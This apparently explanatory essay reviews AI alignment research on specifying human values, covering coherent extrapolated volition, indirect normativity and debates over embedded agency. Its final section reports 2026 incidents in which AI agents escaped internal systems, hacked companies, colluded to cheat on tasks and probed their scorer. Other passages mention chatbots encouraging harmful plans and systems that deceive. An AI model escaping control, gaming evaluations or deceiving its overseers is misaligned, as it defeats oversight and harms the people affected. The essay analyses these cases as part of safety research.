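*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extended this approach to people who break their own plans. Its models allow for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to value rewards much more when they are soon to arrive. A common formula divides a reward's value by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience.

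Suppose *k* is 1, and a woman values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is 3 minutes away and the café is 5, so the doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the meal is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7, and she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, now 2 minutes away, is worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in. If she had foreseen the temptation, she might have taken a longer route to avoid the shop.

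A model that allows only random mistakes would count her purchase as evidence that she prefers doughnuts. The models of Evans and colleagues can infer that she prefers the café and gave in to temptation, especially if she had earlier walked past a closer branch of the same doughnut shop. The researchers also showed human subjects the same choices they had given the models. Like the models, the subjects explained some choices by systematic failings rather than random error, and they appeared to allow for these failings when inferring preferences.

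This agreement shows that the models partly capture how people judge each other, but it doesn't show that the judgements are right. Evans and colleagues decided in advance which departures from good planning to allow, and this is one way to settle the ambiguity between a person's planner and her values. The people in these scenarios also don't know that anyone is modelling them. The student's preferences would be harder to infer if he walked past trucks to mislead the viewers.

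### Prediction without values

Predicting a person, predicting how she will respond to being modelled, and knowing what she values are separate problems. The convergence theorems show that a machine with unlimited computation will, in the limit, learn to predict her if it gives some probability to her actual behaviour. This includes predicting some of her responses to being modelled, because the strategy it learns specifies how she reacts to what the machine does. But the guarantee covers only situations that come up, so it doesn't extend to how she would react to an argument the machine never makes.

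None of the theorems provides the third. In the repeated games that Wyeth and colleagues study, the players learn to predict each other without knowing each other's payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues note that knowing the payoffs would not even help the players, because they do not assume that the others play well.

Someone who knows a person's behaviour perfectly can still miss a large change in her values. Suppose that catching a skipped kitchen becomes worth 3 to the owner, while catching a skipped bathroom is still worth 1. The robot must now skip the kitchen only a quarter of the time to keep her indifferent between checking the two rooms, since 3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾. The robot's payoffs have not changed, so in equilibrium she still checks each room half the time. The change in her values shows up only in how often the robot skips each room.

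## Deciding which of a person's values should count

Designers who tell a machine to serve a person's values have to say which values they mean. People want different things at different times and in different moods, and they also have wishes about which of their wishes to act on. Without that choice, a machine could find the right person, perhaps by Kosoy's search for agents who could have prevented its existence, and predict everything she does, but still have no definite goal.

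### Rival candidates within one person

Four of the cases in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* raise the question of which of a person's values should count. One concerns people who drink in order to lower their inhibitions. Suppose that on Friday afternoon, while sober, a woman wants to be less inhibited for one evening, so she drinks before a party. Once drunk, she wants to sing karaoke and send a colleague a message saying what she thinks of him. On Saturday morning, sober again, she wishes she hadn't done these things. An assistant that ignored her drunk decisions would respect her later regret but override the plan she made while sober, whereas one that did whatever she said at the time would send the message.

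In the second case, a person makes a commitment and later loses the values that led him to make it. Suppose a man of 20 promises to give a tenth of his income to his church for life, and at 40 he no longer believes. An assistant could go by what he wanted when he made the promise, what he wants now, or something he may have valued throughout, which is keeping his word. He could never bind himself to anything if the assistant always followed his current wishes, but always following his earlier ones would let what he wanted at 20 control the rest of his life.

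Weakness of will is a conflict, at a single moment, between what a person does and what they say they want. For example, a man spends his evenings on a simple clicking game although he says he would rather write. An observer who could see every process in his brain would still have to decide whether his actions or his words represent his values.

The last case is social pressure. A woman joins a firm where everyone admires long hours, and she sincerely comes to admire them too. Her values might be the ones she has now, the ones she would have had at another firm, or just her wish to belong. A rule that discards every value people pick up from those around them would discard too much, since most people also learn honesty and kindness that way.

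Wentworth points out that these cases can combine. The party-goer may drink because it gives her an excuse to do what she wanted anyway, and she may regret it on Saturday because of what her friends think. She then does the same thing the following weekend. So her sober regret isn't clearly more genuine than her drunk enjoyment.

In Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences, designers must choose whose standard applies at each step. The proposals below are procedures for making that choice.

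### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

A harder case is Fred's decision to kill Steve, which he justifies by saying that Steve hurts people. Someone who could inspect Fred's mind would find that this is a rationalisation and that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

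Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. The inputs are detailed models of people's minds, possibly complete readouts of their brains, together with everything the AI knows about the world. The AI then follows roughly these steps:

1. Predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had developed in the company of others doing the same.
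2. Estimate how far to trust each prediction.
3. Find the wishes that many people share strongly and few people strongly oppose, and act on those.
4. Let the result revise or replace the procedure itself.

Yudkowsky suggests three measures for the second step. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today. A distant wish should count more as a warning than as an instruction. If people's distant selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with it, but it might stop them from destroying it all. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

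This procedure might give a sensible answer for the party-goer. A version of her who could foresee both the fun and the regret might keep the karaoke and drop the message, and she would readily agree if someone explained why.

But the procedure assumes an answer to one of the questions it is meant to settle. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online encyclopedia article, lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, which includes some increase in self-control. It adds that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. The man with the clicking game is an example, because giving him "more self-control" means siding with the part of him that wants to write.

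Each prediction in the first step is about what an embedded person would value if she were better informed. The AI can't add facts to her brain and leave her values alone, because learning changes the same brain that does the valuing. It therefore has to decide how she would learn as well as what she would learn. Nobody can check the prediction, because the better-informed person never exists.

Arbital describes CEV as unsuitable for a first attempt at advanced AI. It recommends starting with a system that carries out limited tasks, and suggests that people could agree in advance to try CEV later.

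### Defining the target by a hypothetical deliberation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for proposals that specify a way of finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good the speaker would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection."

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) made such a definition precise. Christiano thought it was the first exact specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

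*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) outlines a procedure in which the designers make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment where it can reflect for centuries. The AI's utility function is whatever the simulated person finally settles on. The AI doesn't have to run the simulation, because it can estimate the result, just as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes below 2<sup>2<sup>100</sup></sup>, which is exactly defined but too large for anyone to count to.

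In the discussion *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano separates two ideas in his post. The first is to model a person with the simplest program that fits her recorded inputs and outputs. He came to think this modelling was unnecessary. The second is to extrapolate by working out what she would actually do in favourable surroundings, whereas CEV leaves the AI to decide how a wiser version of her would think.

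This design replaces an embedded person with a dualistic one. The simulated person has fixed inputs and outputs, and nobody can drug her or tamper with what she types. Her conclusion is a mathematical fact, so an AI cannot change it by acting on the world. But if she consults or simulates the AI while deliberating, its choices could affect what she concludes. The protection also depends on the designers including everything that matters about her in the simulation.

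Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* presents another of Christiano's procedures. A person receives a question and has a few days to answer it. She may also put any other question to a function *J*, which replies at once. Let *R*(*J*) stand for the answers she gives with this help. *J* represents her considered judgment if

$$J = R(J)$$

so that thinking further with its help changes none of its answers. A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, provided that answers can be random.

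In chess, for example, she can find out whether White wins from some position by listing White's moves and asking *J* about the position after each one. When a position is checkmate, she answers without help. Correct answers about final positions make the answers about earlier positions correct too, so she ends up with perfect judgments about a game she could never have analysed alone.

Questions about values may have no end point that settles the answer, as checkmate does in chess. If the party-goer is asked whether her drunk wishes should count, and she asks *J* the same question and repeats its reply, then both "yes" and "no" satisfy the equation. Christiano discusses a worse possibility, an answer that, like a virus, causes her to repeat it whatever the question was. He considers this unlikely and expects that very careful checking would prevent it.

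He also describes how to approximate *J*. A powerful predictor guesses her answers 99% of the time, and she works through a training question the other 1%. If the training questions are random, nearly all of them will be gibberish, so a predictor could be right 99.999% of the time and still be wrong about every meaningful question. To fix this, Christiano suggests having the predictor also learn which questions people will ask it, and training it on those.

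Whether the result of deliberation deserves trust depends on who deliberates. A four-year-old's considered judgment about economic policy would be no better than her first reaction. Christiano hopes that adults have passed some threshold for trustworthy deliberation, since they know to ask how to approach a question before answering it. He admits that a wiser being might see us as we see the four-year-old, but thinks our considered judgment would still be much wiser than we are.

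### Starting from the preferences people already have

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda on synthesising a person's preferences stays closer to the person as she is. Its inputs are partial preferences, which are comparisons she makes in her own mental models, usually between two situations that differ in a few respects. For example, "It would be embarrassing to sing in front of my boss" expresses a partial preference. The system can also use her answers to short hypothetical questions she hasn't considered before. Armstrong keeps these short because a long chain of hypotheticals could turn her into someone else.

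The system then translates the partial preferences into statements about the world, weights them, and combines them into one utility function. It adjusts the weights using her preferences about her preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. If she has views on how her preferences should be combined, it uses those to adjust the method too. Armstrong aims for an adequate result and does not claim that it is the only correct one.

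Suppose the party-goer's drunk wish to sing has a strength of 6 and her sober embarrassment a strength of 4. She also thinks drunk wishes should count half, so the wish to sing falls to 3 and the assistant discourages her from singing. But on Friday afternoon she wanted her inhibitions to count half at parties. If the assistant applies both meta-preferences, the score is 3 to 2 in favour of singing. If it applies only the one she still holds on Saturday, the score is 4 to 3 against it. Armstrong's method makes the conflict between her meta-preferences explicit, but the designers' default rules have to settle it.

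An AI also has to fill gaps in a person's preferences, because nobody has compared most of the situations it could bring about. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some of them from others as well as from behaviour. For example, if the party-goer wants to keep her job and needs her colleague's goodwill to do so, the assistant can infer that she wants to keep his goodwill, even if she has never said so.

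Ordinary training treats some kind of feedback as final. If a person's ratings define success, for example, the system can't learn that she rated badly. Demski's *Learning Normativity* proposes a system in which any piece of feedback can be wrong. People can comment on how to interpret feedback, then on how to interpret those comments, and so on without limit.

The party-goer might approve a message while drunk, then tell the assistant to ignore whatever she approves while drunk. A week later, she might explain that she was hungover when she gave that instruction and meant it only for messages to colleagues. The assistant treats each piece of feedback as evidence about the others. It also has to generalise between levels of feedback, because nobody can give feedback at infinitely many levels. Demski also wants people to be able to comment on the whole learning process, including how the system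 reached an answer they accept.

This approach needs no perfected version of the person, but it still relies on counterfactuals wherever she has given no feedback, since the assistant has to predict what she would say and how she would later correct it. The assistant can also influence the person making the corrections. People may struggle to judge the higher levels, as with recursive quantilization.

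### When the order of learning changes the result

Philosophers have long debated full-information accounts of what is good for a person, which closely resemble CEV's first step. According to these accounts, what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts. Such accounts are a kind of ideal preference theory, the family of theories that Muehlhauser and Helm recommend as a basis for machine ethics.

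David Sobel argued against these accounts in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). An informed person has to compare the lives she might lead, and Sobel argues that she can't learn what some lives are like from a description. If she tries each life in turn, then once she has lived in a modern city, she can no longer find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known one. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would then have to recover all the memories at once, and Sobel doubts that one person could keep them all in mind and compare them fairly. A fully informed self might also see her ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that it wasn't worth living.

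The order can matter even when she only learns facts. Suppose a woman would give up $5 a week to spare pigs from harsh conditions. She is going to learn two things. A film shows how the pigs live, and a farmer explains what his village would lose without pig farming. Her reaction to each depends on what she cares about at the time:

- If her figure is $5 or more, the film moves her deeply and adds $3. If it is lower, she sees the pigs' lives as the unpleasant side of a fair trade, and the film adds $1.
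- If her figure is below $7, the farmer wins her sympathy and it falls by $2. If it is higher, she takes what he says as an excuse, and it stays the same.

| Order | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, then farmer | $5 | $8 | $8 |
| Farmer, then film | $5 | $3 | $4 |

She ends up with the same two facts in both cases, and hearing either again would teach her nothing, but her final values differ by a factor of two.

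Beliefs need not depend on the order in which someone learns the facts. If she were an ideal Bayesian working out whether pigs suffer, the film might multiply her odds by 4 and the farmer's evidence might halve them, so odds of 1 to 1 would become 2 to 1 in either order. Her values do depend on the order, because each fact changes her and so changes how she reacts to the next one, and no further fact determines which order was right.

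One reply is that an AI should act only where the different versions of her agree. Suppose pork from well-kept pigs costs $3 a week more, and she would lose $6 worth of enjoyment by giving up pork altogether. Both versions would pay the $3, but only the one who saw the film first would give up pork. An AI could help her buy the better pork and let her decide whether to give it up. Yudkowsky treats spread this way, and Arbital also advises against acting where extrapolated wishes do not cohere.

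That works if enough agreement remains. Suppose a third acceptable route, in which she spends a month in the village before seeing the film, leaves her at $2. The agreement on better pork then disappears. The more routes the designers allow, the less the AI can do, so their list of acceptable routes helps determine her values.

Another reply is that any of these end points would be good enough. The $8 and $4 versions of her both care about pigs to some degree, and neither wants to destroy the world. This is a reasonable defence of CEV against the charge that it would produce nonsense. But anyone who gives this reply abandons the claim that the procedure discovers what she really values, and is judging the end points by standards that somebody has today.

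### What makes a change an improvement

In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) describes the general difficulty that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. Designers of a procedure meant to improve someone's values need an idea of what counts as improvement before it runs.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* finds this assumption implicit in the design of Christiano's simulated brain. Designers might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, or include it because knowing what it is like helps people to sympathise with others. They must also decide how long the simulation should run. The paper argues that each such decision is an ethical one, and that hundreds of simulated years could magnify its effects. If the simulated person settles on a utility function that is only nearly right, Goodhart's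 law implies that an AI optimising it could still produce very bad results.

Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes govern the extrapolation. If Fred doesn't want his hatred to count, it doesn't count. The designers only need to get the starting procedure roughly right, so that it can work out which procedure people would prefer. The preferred procedure then takes over. Different starting procedures may lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky accepts this as long as people would find the resulting world a good place to live.

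Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to check whether the extrapolation had worked, by looking at the predicted outcome and approving or rejecting it. He sees a danger in this, because the judge might reject a good outcome. An American of 1800 who could see the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but appalled by interracial marriage. Some features of a much better future would horrify people today, so horror alone doesn't show that the extrapolation has failed. Without a check, though, people might never notice a real failure. He leaves open whether a judge would be necessary.

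A less demanding test is how well a person's values fit together. If they support one another in the way de Font-Reaulx describes, a change that resolves a conflict among them is an improvement by her own standards. Fred's plan to kill Steve fails this test because it conflicts with much else Fred cares about. We can't use the test to choose between the woman who would pay $8 and the one who would pay $4, since each may have a consistent set of values.

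Even a correct extrapolation of a person's values might not entitle anyone to act on it. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should stop if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate each other badly and like to interfere. He thinks AI systems need different precautions. But he sees little moral difference between shooting someone and giving them a genie that warns them about a fatal wish, then grants it when they insist.

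### When the people disagree with each other

When many people's values count, the designers also need a rule for combining them. CEV could favour a minority over a majority. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. If each person in the 60% has a preference of strength 1 and each person in the 10% has one of strength 8, the minority wins by 80 to 60. This calculation requires a common scale for different people's wishes, and its result depends on how the AI extrapolates each person. If the extrapolated 10% had learned the same facts in a different order and ended up with preferences of strength 4, they would lose by 60 to 40.

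Arbital argues that an AI could still do a lot for people who disagree about almost everything. Nearly everyone would want it to prevent a disaster that would kill them all, and it could let them choose their own pizza toppings. Carlsmith doubts that the agreement is deep, because small differences between people's values may grow as each person reflects and pursues their values to extremes, just as a measure diverges from the goal it stands for when it is strongly optimised. People have similar bodies and genes and share much of their culture, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make their values converge.

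The rule for combining values can also reward people with terrible ones. Bostrom has suggested a parliament in which delegates bargain, and if they fail to agree, a random delegate becomes dictator. In a note of 2023 on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in this. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Even if every other dictator would give people the best outcome, their expected value if bargaining fails is

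$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

The other 99% would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise to do no harm, an outcome worth 0 to the 99%. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining.

Fulfilling each person's extrapolated wishes separately would avoid a collective decision, but Yudkowsky rejects it as a starting point because the designers would have to fix permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. In his example, a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult, so extrapolating faithfully from that mind alone might produce something that isn't recognisably human. A collective procedure could later decide to give everyone separate control, but he thinks separate procedures could not revise the rules that divided them.

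## Whether AI systems that understand human judgement still need this theory

People interpret each other's wishes without a theory of embedded agency. They know that a cat on a keyboard isn't giving instructions, and that a drunk friend may regret the message he wants to send. Language models, which learn from human writing, now make many of the same judgements. If an AI system understands people this well, its designers may not need a mathematical account of what a person is or how a goal can refer to that person's values.

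Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call highly reliable agent designs one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. "Highly reliable agent designs" is MIRI's name for research on how an agent should reason and make decisions. MIRI's agenda also listed value specification and building systems whose mistakes people can correct. Some criticism of the agenda concerns only the research on reasoning and decisions.

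### The argument for the theory

The case that value specification needs a theory of embedded agency has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will pursue some target.
2. The target has to refer to what people value, and the reference has to hold up when the system optimises hard.
3. Ordinary training does not ensure this.
4. Designers therefore have to understand how such a reference works.

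Goodhart's law is the main reason to demand a reference that stays reliable under hard optimisation. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to encourage users' harmful plans, which gives some reason to doubt ordinary training.

In its technical research agenda, MIRI argued for theoretical understanding on the grounds that an agent has to behave as intended even in situations its programmers never imagined. The modest version of this argument is that clearer ideas about agency help developers predict, explain and fix faults in systems they build by other means. In the ambitious version, developers use a precise theory to build an agent they understand from the start.

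In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell also argue more generally that trial and error works well mainly in fields that already have a solid theory, because the theory rules out most of what engineers might try. Language models are evidence against this view, since engineers made them highly capable without a settled theory of how they learn. But making a system capable by trial and error is easier than making it safe that way, because developers can measure most capabilities directly.

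### Shah and Wentworth on common sense

Rohin Shah, who wrote an alignment research newsletter, challenged the claim about training in the discussion under *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*. He expected developers to build machine learning systems with common sense, because most useful tasks require it. He also thought common sense already deals with most, perhaps all, of the problems Wentworth had listed. A system with common sense would ignore the cat without needing a definition of the operator's output channel.

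Shah saw two remaining problems: getting the system to use its common sense when it interprets instructions, and making sure it doesn't try to deceive people. He thought developers would probably solve the first, perhaps just by giving instructions in natural language, which works with human assistants. He considered deception mostly separate from embeddedness, and thought people could learn to detect it in the cases that actually arise, even if they couldn't prove theorems about it.

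Wentworth agreed that people have good intuitions about these cases, but said nobody knew how to turn those intuitions into something an AI could use. He didn't expect AI systems to acquire humanlike common sense by default just because it was useful for other purposes.

Shah answered that people aren't born with common sense either. Toddlers are often too literal and learn to be less so, and he saw no obvious reason why a machine couldn't do the same. Common sense also helps with prediction. If a customer says that a restaurant gave him "a million packets" of hot sauce, a system guessing how many he got will do better if it doesn't take him literally. Shah added that if current methods couldn't produce common sense, he would mainly conclude that they couldn't produce transformative AI.

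Wentworth then narrowed his claim, arguing that the parts of common sense that are useful for almost any goal are not enough to handle human values. If the keyboard starts producing random letters, a sensible system will realise that they don't come from a person. But if its objective refers to the keyboard, it has no reason to care more about the operator's typing than about the random letters.

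Shah agreed about that system, but thought its problem was motivation. A system that maximises the numbers someone enters on a keyboard can know exactly what the operator meant and still ignore it. He hoped to train a different kind of system, using examples of instructions and the actions that people most approved of. Many policies would fit those examples, but he found it plausible that the most natural one would predict what a real person would think of each action and choose the action with the most favourable predicted opinion. In practice, he would also want tools for inspecting the system's internal workings, and training on cases designed to make it fail.

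Wentworth thought the word "natural" brought back the original problem. The policy that best predicts the training data would simulate in detail a human at a keyboard, including the physical set-up that produced the data. It would therefore predict what the person types, which may not be what she wants. An AI that predicts her typing can't solve a problem that she couldn't solve by typing something herself.

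Shah didn't think training would find that policy, because it is so complex. Predicting what a person wants takes much less computation than simulating the room she is sitting in. He stressed that this was an empirical prediction and that nobody could know in advance whether it would hold. He also said it would not hold for systems of unlimited capability. Wentworth said he agreed with all of this.

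The exchange did not settle how capable a system can become before its training favours the wrong policy. Shah's argument could weaken as systems improve, since Christiano and colleagues argue that translation gets more complex as a system's world-model moves away from human concepts.

Training also may not find the accurate policy that uses the fewest resources. In the discussion under *The Plan*, a reader argued that networks learn through small local changes rather than by comparing every possible solution. On this argument, the number of training steps needed to find a solution with 1,000 parts is exponential in 1,000 if the parts do nothing useful until all of them are in place, but exponential only in 50 if each group of 50 is useful as soon as it is complete. The reader had not worked this out rigorously.

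Shah has the stronger case if simulating the room helps a system only when the simulation is complete, and Wentworth does if the system can learn the simulation in pieces that each make it slightly better at predicting what evaluators will approve. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned something like one of these pieces when they worked out which users would reward bad advice, without simulating anyone's surroundings.

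### Barnett's argument from language models

Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had weakened one of MIRI's older claims. People at MIRI had often said that pinpointing human values for a machine was hard, or at least far from trivial, partly because human values are complex and partly because of edge instantiation, in which a system finds an extreme outcome that satisfies its stated goal in a way nobody wanted.

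Barnett claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was already pretty good at telling valuable outcomes from worthless ones. He expected AI systems to do this about as well as humans in the near future, and offered to bet on a precise version of that prediction.

Barnett's claim was about a function that people can use, one that takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement close to what ordinary people would say. If such a function exists, designers can state a target without first writing out what people value, and they would need much less theory about what it means to refer to values. Barnett was not claiming that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still be no help to its designers, because it might lie about those values or stay silent.

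One reply was that the hard part had always been getting an AI to pursue human values. Barnett accepted that this was a separate problem, so his argument does not refute the claim about training. He was unsure how difficult the problem was and thought there was little strong evidence either way. Nate Soares of MIRI, a co-author of its agenda, counted "picking something worth optimizing for" as less than a fifth of the alignment problem, so good news about that part could have only a limited effect on his overall view.

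Another reader replied that the two sides were using the same phrase for functions that capture different values. Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked about their values or presented with a situation. MIRI meant something closer to the result of coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4's agreement with ordinary judgements is good evidence about values in Barnett's sense. It is much weaker evidence about what people would want after learning more, since nobody has those answers to compare with the model's.

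The critics also said that an AI's judgement has to be much better than "pretty good". Barnett replied that if AI systems had to be more moral than people, he couldn't see where MIRI thought the danger came from.

One reason a system that understands human judgement could still fail is that it searches through many plans. Suppose a model judges 999 plans in 1,000 correctly, but gives the remaining plan, which is disastrous, a higher score than any good plan. A system that considers 10 plans and picks the highest score has about a 1% chance of choosing a disastrous one. If it considers 10,000 plans, the chance is above 99.99%. A person with the same error rate would do much less harm because she considers fewer plans.

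The example assumes that errors affect plans at random and always make them look better than they are. Real errors may be milder, and a second model might catch some of them. A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and combining predictors was only a partial remedy in the 2026 tests of unsupervised elicitation.

### How exact the reference has to be

Paul Christiano argues that a small error in the reference need not be fatal. A system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that its user would not approve of being killed. In his view, if its interpretation of her values is anywhere near right, it will ask her what to do and avoid manipulating her, which will gradually correct its interpretation. He compares the right behaviour to a point surrounded by a massive crater of behaviour that is good enough, so designers only have to land somewhere in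 the crater.

Christiano's argument is the best one against demanding a perfect reference. But it depends on the system continuing to treat its user's corrections as corrections, and Carey's robot with the sign error did not. Christiano could answer that such a robot starts well outside the basin of attraction.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how to measure how close a model is to being correct. Skalse and Abate's worst-case results on small errors show that an almost correct model of how people behave doesn't guarantee an almost correct account of what they want. These results don't apply directly to Christiano's argument, because it is about systems that learn which actions people would approve of.

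### Dewey's doubts about MIRI's agenda

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the observation-utility maximiser in 2011, published his doubts about research on highly reliable agent designs. He was then leading technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded MIRI. He accepted much of the case for the research. He thought AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason and choose, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced AI unless they had a description of how it worked that gave them confidence in it.

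Dewey doubted that MIRI's research would supply that description. He thought there was about a 25% chance that its results would apply to early advanced AI. He also estimated a chance of about 20% that the theory would help significantly if it matured while researchers did little other alignment work. Since other work was likely, he reduced that figure to about 10%.

Dewey's main reason was that he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix its problems. AIXI was the closest example. Two accomplished researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but it had apparently not been applied to real systems. Approximating an ideal theory so that it could run on a real computer might also destroy the properties that made it attractive.

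He also noted how few AI researchers supported the approach. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but the reviews overall suggested that the work would do little to reduce risk. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual writing style and its position outside academia explained the lack of support. He believed something similar had happened with MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was good philosophy that most philosophers had overlooked. But the reviewers had generally understood the papers, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, whom he trusted most, were also sceptical.

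Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also act cautiously and consult people in unfamiliar situations. If this approach needed deeper theory, he expected some early failures to show this. He made an exception for failures that appear only once a system is very capable, such as when it behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

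Soares replied that basic theory, such as the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, helps developers choose the right tools and tell whether they are making progress. Some early choices are also hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, which was still causing security flaws decades later.

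Soares didn't expect advanced AI to be free of bugs. He thought the most likely outcome for a careful team was failing to build such a system at all, or seeing that its system was misaligned but being unable to fix it in time.

The following years partly supported Dewey. Developers built the leading AI systems by training large networks on human text and feedback rather than deriving them from a theory of ideal agents. However, his doubts were about the research on reasoning and decision-making. He noted that value specification had attracted much more interest from AI researchers, and some later results on it, such as Lang and colleagues' analysis of human feedback, apply to methods in use.

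Despite his doubts, Dewey favoured continuing to fund the research at roughly its existing scale. Few others were likely to pay for it, and he wanted people to be able to find out if he was wrong.

### Whether intelligence has simple laws

The AI researcher Richard Ngo traced his own scepticism to his doubts about a mindset he called "realism about rationality". A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be something like momentum, which physicists can define with a precise equation and prove things about. Ngo thought it was probably more like evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't define this way because it depends on almost everything about an organism and its environment.

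His objection applies mainly to the claim that a good reference requires a theory. If reasoning and values have no simple structure, researchers could work for decades on the mathematics of ideal agents and learn little about real ones. He also included in the realist mindset the belief that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, so a sceptic might doubt that a capable system must have a single target.

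Ngo applied the same doubt to people. He thought a much smarter version of a person might still be a jumble of parts, and that there might be no single correct way to make someone smarter while keeping her values. The woman whose concern for pigs depends on whether she sees the film or hears the farmer first would be consistent with this view.

In a later comment, he said the central disagreement was over how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence tells us about the AI systems people worry about. Someone could accept that AIXI is the correct limit and still doubt that it resembles anything likely to exist. This objection is weaker against the modest case for the theory. Biologists explain a great deal with the concept of fitness even though they have no general equation for it, and "embedded agent" could be useful in the same way.

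Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically" and now holds a view very close to the one he had criticised. He thinks researchers should treat subjects such as ethics and sociology much more like physics. *Richard Ngo's shortform* also argues that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning roughly that they apply to groups as well as to individual minds. On this view, evidence from economics and politics could improve technical work on alignment, and it is easier to collect than evidence about superintelligent machines.

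### Targets written in ordinary language

Developers now state much of what they want from an AI system in natural language. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, each describing how the company's models should behave. Developers can have a language model compare pairs of answers using the principles in such a document, then train the system to give the kind of answer that wins these comparisons.

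This differs greatly from specifying values by writing a utility function. Designers can use a document to instruct a system to serve the person it is working for, not whatever comes through the keyboard. They don't have to define "person", because the system has learned how people use the word. The document is therefore a pointer to values that relies on the system's own concepts. This is close to what Shah expected from instructions in natural language, and it weakens the claim that designers need a formal definition before they can state a target.

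A sentence in the document still affects the system only through training. If a model judges the answers, the system learns to produce answers that this model rates highly, and an answer can look considerate without being so. Friedl and colleagues' result implies that the system may also learn to match the judge instead of the principle.

The words may also fail in cases their writers never considered. A constitution that forbids deception relies on the system's concept of deception, and that concept might not cover the system's dealings with us, as the example of ant traps suggested. If the system lets them, developers can revise the document when they notice such a gap, which is an advantage over a fixed utility function.

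### What AI agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether trained systems act on what they know about people's wishes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay marking a year since the book of that name, describes AI agents that got out of OpenAI's internal systems and onto the internet, began hacking other companies in July, and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents in a July incident seemed to be driven mainly by trying to understand the evaluation's scorer.

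This supports the claim that ordinary training does not ensure a good target. Models of this kind can usually explain why a developer wouldn't want them to break into another company's computers. If these agents could have explained it too, they had the common sense that Shah expected, but they did not act on it. That would be the problem of motivation that he and Wentworth had both recognised.

It is also some evidence that capable systems pursue targets over many steps. The agents' concern with how the scorer would measure their work resembles wireheading. However, an agent that wants to know how a scorer works may still intend to do the task. The agents may also have been trying to do well in one evaluation, with no lasting goal of getting high scores.

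The incidents are much weaker evidence that developers need a theory of embedded agency. Stronger isolation, closer monitoring or different training might prevent similar behaviour, and developers can isolate a test better without defining what a person is. Long before such a case occurred, however, the theory described an evaluation in which agents can study and reach their own scorer.

### Where the research stands

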